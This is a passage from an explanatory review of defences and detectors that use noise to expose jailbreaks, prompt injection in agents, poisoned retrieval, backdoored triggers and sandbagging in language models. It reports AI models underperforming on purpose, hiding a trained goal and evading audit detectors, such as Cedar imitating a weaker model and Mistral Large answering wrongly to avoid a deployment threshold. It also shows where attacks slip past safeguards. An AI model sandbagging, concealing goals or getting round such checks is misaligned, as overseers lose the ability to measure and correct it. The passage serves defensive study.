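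Examining the model may help detect triggers that examining the input would miss. When Ren and colleagues tested IAD, one of the five attacks in their study, activation noise still drove the network towards the target class. The tester doesn't need to preserve the trigger, or even have an image that contains it.

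## Can noise expose a manipulated prompt or document?

Some jailbreaks, like doctored images, are easily disrupted by noise. The attacker adds a suffix to a request that a language model would refuse. The suffix is a string of characters that a search program has refined until the model complies, and it usually looks like gibberish to a person. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that these suffixes tend to stop working after a few random edits, and they based a defence on this finding.

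### Editing copies of a prompt

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and alters a fixed share of the characters in each. The edits can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know where an adversarial suffix starts or whether the prompt has one. The model answers every copy, and an automated judge decides whether each answer complies with a harmful request. If more than half comply, SmoothLLM returns one of those answers. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless ones. The method adapts randomized smoothing for images, replacing pixel noise with random character changes.

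The researchers tried three kinds of edit. An insertion adds random characters, a swap replaces scattered characters, and a patch replaces a run of neighbouring ones. Without edits, the suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Altering 10% of the suffix cut this to below 1% for two kinds of edit. (The main text names insertions and patches, while a figure caption names swaps.)

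Other results in the same paper suggest that 1% is too optimistic for a single edited copy. With two copies and 10% of the prompt altered, attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 13.9% of the time with swaps, 19.1% with insertions and 39.8% with patches. One copy should do no better, since the defence should fail with two only if the model complies with both. A patch can miss the suffix altogether, which scattered swaps almost never do. With swaps and more than six copies, the success rate fell below 1% on both models.

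The edits also damage ordinary prompts. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report a variant that reduces this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote comes out harmless. As described, that rule would give the attacker the jailbroken answer exactly when the edits had disrupted the attack, so the description probably contains a mistake.

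The vote can block an attack without revealing it, because an ordinary prompt also gets mostly harmless answers. To expose a jailbreak, the tester has to compare the model's response to the original prompt with its responses to the edited copies. A prompt is suspicious if the model complies with it but refuses most of the copies.

### How many edits hit the suffix

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee for SmoothLLM by assuming that an attack fails if at least k characters of its suffix change, and works otherwise. Under this assumption, which they call k-instability, the guarantee depends on how many random edits land in the suffix.

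Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, the last 100 are the suffix, and k is 5. SmoothLLM picks 20 characters at random. The probability that exactly i of them are in the suffix is:

P(i) = C(100, i) × C(100, 20 − i) / C(200, 20)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Adding up the values for i from 0 to 4 gives 0.4%, so the chance of hitting at least five is 99.6%. A random replacement sometimes matches the character it replaces, which lowers the figure to 99.5% with 100 possible characters.

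Call this probability α. With N copies, the defence succeeds if at least half of them defeat the attack:

success = sum of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for every t from N/2 to N

If α, the chance that a single noisy copy defeats the attack, were only 80%, a vote among ten copies would defeat it 99.4% of the time. But voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If it took 15 changed characters to stop the attack, fewer than 2% of copies would defeat it, and a vote among ten would almost never do so.

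Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the same two models. Attack success didn't drop to zero at any particular number of edits. It fell steeply at first and then levelled off. For swaps on Llama 2, they fitted this curve, where k is the number of altered characters:

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

After ten changes, this gives about 2%, and their curve for patches gives about 10%. Some of what remains may be scoring error, because Robey and colleagues noticed that some judges count a reply as a jailbreak when the model only objects that the question makes no sense.

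The new certificate replaces the strict assumption with a probabilistic one. If at least k characters change, the attack may still work, but with a probability of at most ε. The lower limit for a single copy becomes:

α ≥ (1 − ε) × probability of altering at least k characters of the suffix

In the 200-character example, an ε of 5% lowers the figure from 99.6% to 94.6%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider an organisation that wants 95% protection for Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. The curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. For 240-character prompts with 100-character suffixes and 10% edits, they suggest ten copies. Two would be enough by their formula, since each copy defeats the attack at least 93% of the time and the attack succeeds only if both copies fail.

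That result assumes that each suffix fails in at least 95% of sufficiently edited copies, but the curve is an average over many suffixes. The average success rate would also be 5% if one suffix in twenty survived every edit and the others survived none, and using more copies would not stop the surviving suffix. An organisation relying on the certificate would need to check how success varies between suffixes as well as the average.

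The researchers also tried PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary prose. Its success rate fell more slowly as they changed more characters, and levelled off at a higher level. Robey and colleagues had found the same weakness: SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### Noise that brings back a refusal

In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) add noise to a prompt's embeddings instead of its characters, and search for a refusal instead of taking a vote. They reason that an attacker usually starts with a prompt the model refuses and revises it until the model complies, so a successful jailbreak is probably close to prompts the model refuses.

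Their detector changes the embedding of the last token or of randomly chosen tokens, then runs the model. It flags the prompt if the model refuses within a fixed number of tries. It needs several tries because stronger noise doesn't steadily make refusals more likely. When the researchers tested a wide range of noise strengths in small steps, refusals and unchanged answers alternated, and beyond a strength of about 20 the model mostly produced gibberish.

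To save time, the detector first tries noise directions that worked before, then random strengths. In Qwen 2.5, for example, successful noise often moved an embedding close to the one for "aquarium". Detection reached about 90% within 50 tries.

These are the shares of successful jailbreaks that the detector caught, by attack, with its false alarm rates on two sets of ordinary prompts:

| | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
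|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PAIR | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Random search | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| I-FSJ | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| False alarms, AlpacaEval | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms, IFEval | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Two of the perfect scores for Llama 2 mean little, because GCG succeeded on it only 3% of the time and PAIR 0% even without a defence. The defence is clearly weakest against AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several strategies. GuardReasoner, a separate model that screens prompts, caught more of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks (65% to 76%) but also flagged 24% to 38% of ordinary prompts.

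The low false alarm rates come from tests on general instructions, such as IFEval's 541 tests of whether a model follows directions. Few of these are likely to prompt a refusal. A nurse's question about lethal doses is much more likely to, and noise might make the model refuse it, so the detector needs testing on legitimate but sensitive questions.

Lin and colleagues also retested SmoothLLM. On Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model, it reduced GCG's success rate from 19% to 12% and PAIR's from 31% to 25%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which rates the quality of its answers, fell from 68.7 to 17.2. That is a far larger drop than the six points on PIQA, though garbled prompts probably harm open-ended answers more than multiple-choice ones.

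Outsiders can't add noise to the embeddings of a commercial model, so the researchers ran the search on an open model, converted the noisy embeddings into the nearest words, and sent the altered prompts to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. They detected 56% to 83% of jailbreaks, depending on the model and attack, when they used many altered versions of each prompt, and 18% to 33% when they used one. Testing more versions also makes a legitimate prompt more likely to be refused at least once, so the higher detection rates are hard to judge without the corresponding false alarm rates.

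### Manipulation in ordinary language

*SmoothLLM*'s guarantee holds only for attacks that a few typing errors can break. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks written in fluent language. They collected 100 from public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion weights. For each defence, they stated its central assumption and predicted how the defence would fail before looking at the results.

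One defence rewords the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* proposed this in 2024 because character edits reduced performance on ordinary prompts too much.

| Defence | Assumption | Why it fails on fluent manipulation | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM: alter characters | The attack sits in a fragile suffix | The meaning survives typing errors | 15.17% |
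| Erase-and-Check: delete the end and check the rest | The attack is confined to the end | The intent runs through the whole text | 13.16% |
| Semantic smoothing: reword | Rewording breaks the attack | The attack is in the meaning, which rewording keeps | 16.00% |
| Self-denoised smoothing: mask words and have the model fill them in | Filling the gaps removes the attack | The model rebuilds the request from its context | 10.66% |

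The audit also tried a filter that flags improbable text, but the filter flagged nothing in 3,000 tests. Fluent jailbreaks are about as probable as ordinary prompts, or more so.

The averages depend mostly on two models, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, because the other four refused all 100 prompts even without a defence. With SmoothLLM, attack success rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1. Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise to the defence, with a p-value of about 0.03, but they tested 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for multiple comparisons.

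The audit's other results give a second reason to doubt that SmoothLLM does harm. Erase-and-Check is designed to block prompts, not rewrite them, so it shouldn't be able to make a model comply. Yet with Erase-and-Check in place, attack success on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11%. Either the test didn't follow that design, or differences that large can arise between runs for other reasons. The audit is good evidence that SmoothLLM doesn't help much against these prompts, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

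Self-denoised smoothing helped one model, Granite, cutting attack success from 56% to 28%, a statistically significant drop. On Phi-4, attack success rose by 12 percentage points, but that increase was not statistically significant.

Some kinds of noise can expose manipulated prompts even when they are written in fluent language. The audit didn't include embedding noise, which the detector from Lin and colleagues uses. That detector caught 87% of PAIR's prompts on Qwen 2.5 and all of them on Vicuna, although those prompts are also prose. Noise in the embeddings can change how a model responds to a sentence even when typing errors wouldn't change the sentence's meaning.

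### Refusals that give way

Adding noise to a prompt can also stop a model from refusing a request it should refuse. Pratap and colleagues suggest that this happened with Phi-4 because the noise left the request intelligible but made the text less like the requests the model had learned to refuse.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) measured how stable refusals are when requests are reworded. It tested 25 variants of each of 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.37% of the variants, and GPT-4.1 with 5.28%. But at least one variant succeeded for 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1.

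These escapes were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had a 4.37% chance of escaping on each of 25 attempts, about two thirds would have escaped at least once. The type of request mattered more than the type of rewording. Among variants asking for the text of ransomware notes, 16% got through on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while none asking for malware code got through on either model.

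Some of the escapes may not be errors, because some variants asked for a more general description or added safety limits, and a model can reasonably answer a milder request. Other escapes may be due to chance, since the study describes no baseline from repeated runs.

Voting protects against the rare cases in which an edited copy of a harmful prompt gets an answer instead of a refusal. If each edited copy has a 5% chance of being answered, more than half of ten copies would be answered about three times in a million. At 24% per copy, this would happen 1.6% of the time. A tester who sends only one edited copy lacks this protection and may get a harmful answer to a prompt that the model would have refused unedited.

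### Masking the user's request

Detecting manipulation hidden in a document requires a different comparison. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs an AI agent twice, first normally and then with the same emails, web pages and files but a different request. The second run replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the documents.

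Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise next week's meetings, and a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger. MELON stops the email if the agent tries to send it both in the normal run and in a run without the user's request. As in the blending test for images, the warning sign is an output that stays the same after a change that should have altered it.

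MELON compares only tool calls, the commands an agent uses to take actions such as sending an email or transferring money. It converts a description of each call into an embedding and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between a call from the original run and one from the masked run exceeds 0.8. It also stores the masked run's calls for later comparison, because an agent with no other task may reach the planted one sooner. Comparing whole responses worked less well because the wording around a malicious call varied between runs even when the call didn't. The strongest attack then succeeded 17.33% of the time on GPT-4o, against 0.95% when MELON compared only tool calls.

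MELON was tested against four kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 combinations of user task and planted task. The tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, and o3-mini, from 2025.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed with no attack, no defence | Tasks completed with no attack, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% | 80.41% | 68.04% |
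| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% | 57.73% | 50.52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% | 1.27% | 74.88% | 63.92% |

The protection lowers performance on ordinary tasks by 7 to 12 points and requires about twice as many model calls. Repeating the user's request in the prompt recovered most of the loss for GPT-4o, which then completed 76.29% of ordinary tasks, with an attack success rate of 0.32%.

On GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, and they may be right, but the user could have written the list. Masking can't distinguish instructions a user deliberately delegated to a document from ones someone else planted there, because the agent's action depends on the document in both cases.

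The method also misses attacks that don't need a tool. Of 66 missed attacks the researchers examined, 73% succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase.

Zhu and colleagues describe the defence as provable, but the proof covers an extended version that averages the results of n different neutral requests. If the average similarity for harmless runs is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, then:

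false alarm rate ≤ e^(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, the limit is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, apparently by mistake.) The formula requires independent errors, which are unlikely here because the same model reads the same documents every time. An email that misleads it under one neutral request may well mislead it under most of the others.

### Separating the documents

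Many systems answer questions by searching for relevant passages and giving them to a language model together, so a single malicious passage can influence the whole answer. RobustRAG, the method Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers.

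Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain, and one of six retrieved passages claims that it is Mount Fuji. If the system divides the passages into three pairs and the model answers from each pair separately, the false claim can affect only one answer. The other two might be "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", which agree even though the wording differs. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the answers and keeps those that appear in enough of them. Each keyword counts once per answer, so the malicious passage adds only one to the count for "Fuji", however often it repeats the word. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

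On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for the ordinary method. For 38% of questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained. The tests mostly assumed one malicious passage in ten. In actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier.

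RobustRAG is a defence, but testers can also use its separate answers to find the source of a problem. If the answer from one group of passages differs from the rest, they can read that group first. An outdated or mistaken page would stand out in the same way. Separating the passages can also lose information, because a question may need facts from two passages that end up in different groups.

The method can work only if useful passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person couldn't give a reliable answer from the passages alone. The same limit affects *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence for models including GPT-5 mini, which draws several subsets of three from eight retrieved texts. In its standard test, one of the eight is malicious, and a random subset avoids it 62.5% of the time. With two malicious texts, only 36% of subsets would avoid both.

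## Can noise expose behaviour hidden in a language model?

Pure static can push a backdoored image classifier towards the attacker's target class, as the titration curves showed. Random text is much less likely to expose a backdoor in a language model. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the trigger is three particular tokens at the start of the prompt. A tester who puts three random tokens there hits the trigger with probability:

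(1/50,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

At 1,000 random prompts per second, finding the trigger would take about 4,000 years on average. If a million random prompts raised no alarm, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million set off the behaviour. That is also true of this backdoored model, so this result wouldn't rule out a backdoor like this one. Typing errors and paraphrases don't help much either, because the altered prompts are still close to ordinary ones, and the attacker wants the model to behave normally on those.

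The odds improve if the backdoor also responds to inputs close to its trigger. If any of 100 tokens would work in each position, the probability rises to about one in 125 million, and the search takes about 35 hours. If a single correct token already has a visible effect, the tester can work out each position separately, in at most 150,000 tries.

Some backdoors do respond to phrases that only resemble their triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B using trigger phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying a short list of famous politicians.

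Poisoned training can also have side effects that appear without the trigger. In the same study, backdoors that changed the tone of a model's answers raised its score on TruthfulQA by up to 10 points, while backdoors that stopped it refusing lowered the score. But the researchers measured these shifts against a copy trained without the poisoned examples. A tester who has only the suspect model doesn't know what it would have scored without the poisoning.

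### Recovering planted triggers

*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The attacks aim to make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write negatively about anything, or write negatively about one person. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and a Gen-Z writing style. In most of the models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

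This table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each objective, with the rate for the same model without the trigger in brackets:

| Model | Answers harmful requests | Labels harm as safe | Negative tone | Negative about one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% (11%) | 100% (13%) | 83% (2%) | 95% (0%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 22% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 85% (1%) | 63% (0%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 5% (2%) | 92% (3%) |
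| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% (23%) | 15% (1%) | 71% (1%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% (45%) | 70% (0%) | 75% (3%) | 55% (0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% (0%) | 96% (8%) | 8% (1%) | 100% (0%) |

Some of the backdoors barely work, so failing to find them would matter less.

The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and can't be certain that the model is poisoned. A detection method succeeds if it finds the planted trigger and the trigger clearly outperforms other strings.

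The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each entry into about 150 prompts. They ranked the entries by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a tester who tried the trigger could often recognise it, but not that a tester would have tried it. The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted it at the position used in training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random list of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger about half the time, and a tester could try all 50,000. A list of single tokens would not include "the year is 2027", which is several tokens long.

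Other strings can also outrank the trigger. On one Qwen 3 4B model, the trigger for answering harmful requests ranked 345th. On another, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the ranking did not help identify the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that almost anything can jailbreak as suspicious in itself. This vulnerability is a sensible reason not to use the model, though poor safety training could also cause it.

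Three gradient-guided searches never found a planted trigger. The basic version adjusts a five-token suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many suffixes can do that, so the search finds an ordinary jailbreak instead.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how the input and the weights interact. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing (or for another behaviour under test), θ its weights in the last few layers, and x the input. They calculated:

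M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

This table of second derivatives gives how fast each weight's influence on refusal changes as the input changes. Its largest stretching factor, σ₁, is the most that M can magnify a small change in the input. When the model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. The score for a candidate string c is therefore a ratio:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

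The politicians' names that set off the Biden backdoor scored between 0.14 and 0.22. A filter that kept only strings that scored at most 0.80 and worked at least 30% of the time removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70 instead, so the 0.80 cut-off needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

The researchers trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, a backdoor that needs no special wording to trigger it. A substitution test like those in bias audits could expose this by comparing the tone of answers about different people, but only if the tester included Musk.

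### Feeding a model its own answers

A tester can also let the model generate the inputs. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) started with an ordinary prompt, sent the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeated this for up to ten steps. Each step was a new conversation, so the model saw only its last answer. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had learned in its latest training, including the backdoor.

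In one run, a backdoored Granite 4.0 model received the prompt "Can you help me?" and replied with a question about what the user needed. By the third step, its output was a question about what kind of data the user had, and by the fifth, it was a request to share the data. At the sixth step, the model produced one of the planted malicious outputs. The clean model stayed on topic for all ten steps.

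The researchers compared these loops with sending the same prompt ten times, using 20 starting prompts on each of six models:

| Model | Backdoored: loops that exposed it | Backdoored: repeated prompts that exposed it | Clean: false alarms from loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 3B | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
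| Qwen 3 8B | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 15B | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Loops exposed a backdoor from 23 of the 120 starting points, compared with one for repeated prompts. That starting point, "I lost my credentials can you help", is close to the triggers for stealing login details.

Hasan and Hossain count this as detection in five of the six models. Llama 3.2 is one of the five, but its result is doubtful because its clean version triggered more alarms than its backdoored version. A harmless mention of surveillance cameras caused one of the false alarms.

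They also argue that trying many prompts can make up for a low success rate per prompt. If each prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 98.6% of the time. But the rate varied from 0% to 50% between models, and more prompts would help little with a model like Gemma 3, on which none of the 20 worked.

The backdoors were also unusually prominent, making up 80% of the examples in the models' final training. About nine tenths of those examples concerned stolen credentials or similar data, so it isn't surprising that such a model drifts towards asking for data. The clean models weren't trained on the harmless examples that made up the other 20%, so some of the differences in style could come from the extra training rather than the backdoor.

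Repeating a prompt is also a weak comparison because it explores nothing new. Two hundred varied prompts would have been a fairer comparison. Without them, the experiment can't show whether feeding answers back works better than asking about more topics.

### Adding noise to the weights

Some testers add noise to the model's weights rather than its input. They mostly use this to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might sandbag so that its developers underestimate how dangerous it is, or a developer might train it to sandbag in order to avoid regulation.

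In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that noise should make an honest model perform worse. In a sandbagging model, noise might disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, so the score would rise before falling.

They added Gaussian noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, repeated this with five random draws, and calculated:

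improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

They made models sandbag in three ways. Some models were told to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked, which means they were trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The last model, Mistral Large, was told to do its best, but came across a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths.

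These are some of the results. WMDP tests knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Model | Test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3 medium | ARC | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.56 |
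| Mistral 7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version gained more in every comparison. A simple classifier given only the ratios identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models outside its training data. However, Llama 3 8B's normal ratio on GSM8K (1.14) was almost as high as its sandbagging ratio on WMDP (1.18). Normal ratios can exceed 1 by luck, because the tester keeps the best of about 500 noisy results.

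A high ratio isn't always evidence of hidden knowledge, either. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means Phi-3 medium originally scored below 10%. Guessing on a four-option exam scores about 25%, so noise that only made its answers random would have given a ratio of at least 2.6. The tester should check whether the noisy score is well above guessing.

Guessing can't explain the result for Mistral Large, which had to work out numerical answers. It solved two thirds of 30 problems without noise, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30. If noise had no effect, each version would have about a five-in-a-million chance of solving all 30, so a perfect score would be very unlikely even among 500 versions. Noise wasn't needed to catch this model, though, because it had written in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to avoid exceeding the threshold.

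Hughes and colleagues tested a related idea by removing parts of their backdoored models. Removing half of the attention heads, the parts that combine information from different tokens, cut the success rate of the backdoors that stop a model refusing from 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. With the backdoors for negative tone, removing 90% of a model's parts reduced its MMLU score to chance, but the backdoor's measured success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Damaging a model therefore doesn't always disrupt the planted behaviour before it disrupts the model's general abilities.

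### An audit with an opposing team

The models in Tice and colleagues' study all date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had designed them to defeat a detector. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The red team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

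The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after the rules allowed them to train the models. In the first round, they wrote that only a model called Cedar was fit for use, but Cedar was sandbagging. The red team had trained it from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, including its token probabilities, so Cedar's mistakes looked like a small model's genuine mistakes.

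After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers added noise to the weights. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were large, at about 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would miss about 40% of sandbagging cases and flag about 36% of the others.

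Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable and can't separate sandbagging from ordinary underperformance, such as when a model does badly because the prompt doesn't suit it. In their tests, noise about doubled the scores of models that were merely instructed to sandbag. Noise may disrupt a model's response to an instruction more easily than behaviour that training has spread through its weights. This can't be the whole explanation, since noise had large effects on both of Tice and colleagues' password-locked models. The audit's tasks were also harder, and imitation of a real weaker model may be harder to disrupt.

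The second sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools used the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed normally, so a tester who varied the spacing, as in the fragility tests on standard exams, could have discovered the sandbagging by accident. Cedar's password was a string of special tokens that ordinary text never contains, so random edits would almost never produce it.

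Shuffling the answer options is another simple test, and it does not require access to the weights. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models instructed to underperform favoured certain answer positions. But the finding concerns prompted sandbagging, which adding noise to the weights also detected fairly easily.

### Adding noise to the activations

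Noise in the activations has also had mixed results. In one set of experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, a 2024 model, noise made truthful answers more common, including admissions that the model had followed a hint in the prompt. But on a password-locked maths model, noise brought no improvement at temperature zero. When the model sampled its tokens, even the best of 100 noise patterns helped only slightly.

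A separate audit used a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and not to reveal it. When they asked the model to explain its odd behaviour, about 0.1% to 0.2% of its answers revealed the goal. Adding noise to its activations raised this to about 0.7%. At that rate, a tester needs about 430 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disclosure, and would then have to recognise it among hundreds of other answers, some of them probably made nonsensical by the noise. The test may also have been harder than a realistic one, because the model was trained to avoid the subject, and noise might disrupt a trained habit less than it disrupts deliberate concealment.

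EleutherAI, a research organisation, compared the two kinds of noise on models from an earlier benchmark called Poser, some of which had been deliberately trained to be harmful. Strong noise in the activations changed the outputs of the harmful models more than those of the others, as the benchmark's creators had found. Noise in the weights changed the harmful models' outputs slightly less on average, and it separated the two groups poorly. Restricting the noise to a single layer didn't help.

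EleutherAI measured how much the outputs changed, not whether a test score improved, so this result doesn't directly contradict Tice and colleagues. It does show that a method that works in one part of a network may fail in another. EleutherAI also tried adding noise to the weights to detect unusual inputs. One version had an AUC of 0.38, which is worse than chance, and another reached 0.57. Methods that examined the activations directly scored up to 0.76.

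A model may also be able to detect noise added inside it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that models could report such noise when asked. Olmo 3.1 32B rarely reported it but could accurately identify where it was applied. A model that was hiding something might therefore behave differently during a noise test, although the experiment didn't examine this.

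### From test models to real ones

Researchers planted the hidden behaviour in most of these models themselves, so they can enter the password and confirm that a sandbagging model's score rises. Someone testing an unfamiliar model can't run that check. If noise raises the model's score by 10%, the tester won't know whether the model was sandbagging or the original prompt was poor.

How researchers create these models also affects the results. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training may produce something closer to a reflex than a strategy. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did, or it might adapt to the test and be harder to catch. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's understanding of its situation, and a list of tokens would not include such triggers.

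Failures on test models are therefore more informative than successes. Ten-step loops missed the backdoor in Gemma 3 even though it dominated the model's final training, so they are unlikely to expose a weaker backdoor of the same kind. Their success with Qwen 3 is much less useful for predicting whether they would expose a backdoor in a model trained on a few poisoned examples among millions of normal ones.

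A tester who suspects sandbagging may be able to recover the missing ability without learning why it was missing. In the audit, training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that task. It also improved some of the honest models, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend it to developers, because a test of dangerous abilities needs to measure what a model can do, whatever the reason for a low score. However, the method requires a correct demonstration, which may be impossible to supply for open-ended work such as research.

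## Does an alarm prove deliberate manipulation?

If manipulation is rare, most of an accurate detector's alarms can still be false. Suppose someone has manipulated 1 input in 10,000, and a detector has the headline figures of the log-odds test, 99% detection and 1% false alarms. For a million inputs, the results would be:

| | Manipulated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
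| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, slightly under 1%, are correct. The detector is still useful, because checking just the flagged inputs will find nearly all the manipulated ones. But anyone who treated every alarm as proof would accuse about 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor limiting such software. In the example, perfect detection would add only one correct alarm, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be correct.

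The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

The odds of manipulation start at 1 to 9,999, and the alarm multiplies them by 99, which gives about 1 to 101. The strength of other evidence likewise depends on how much more often it occurs with manipulation than without.

### Adding a second test

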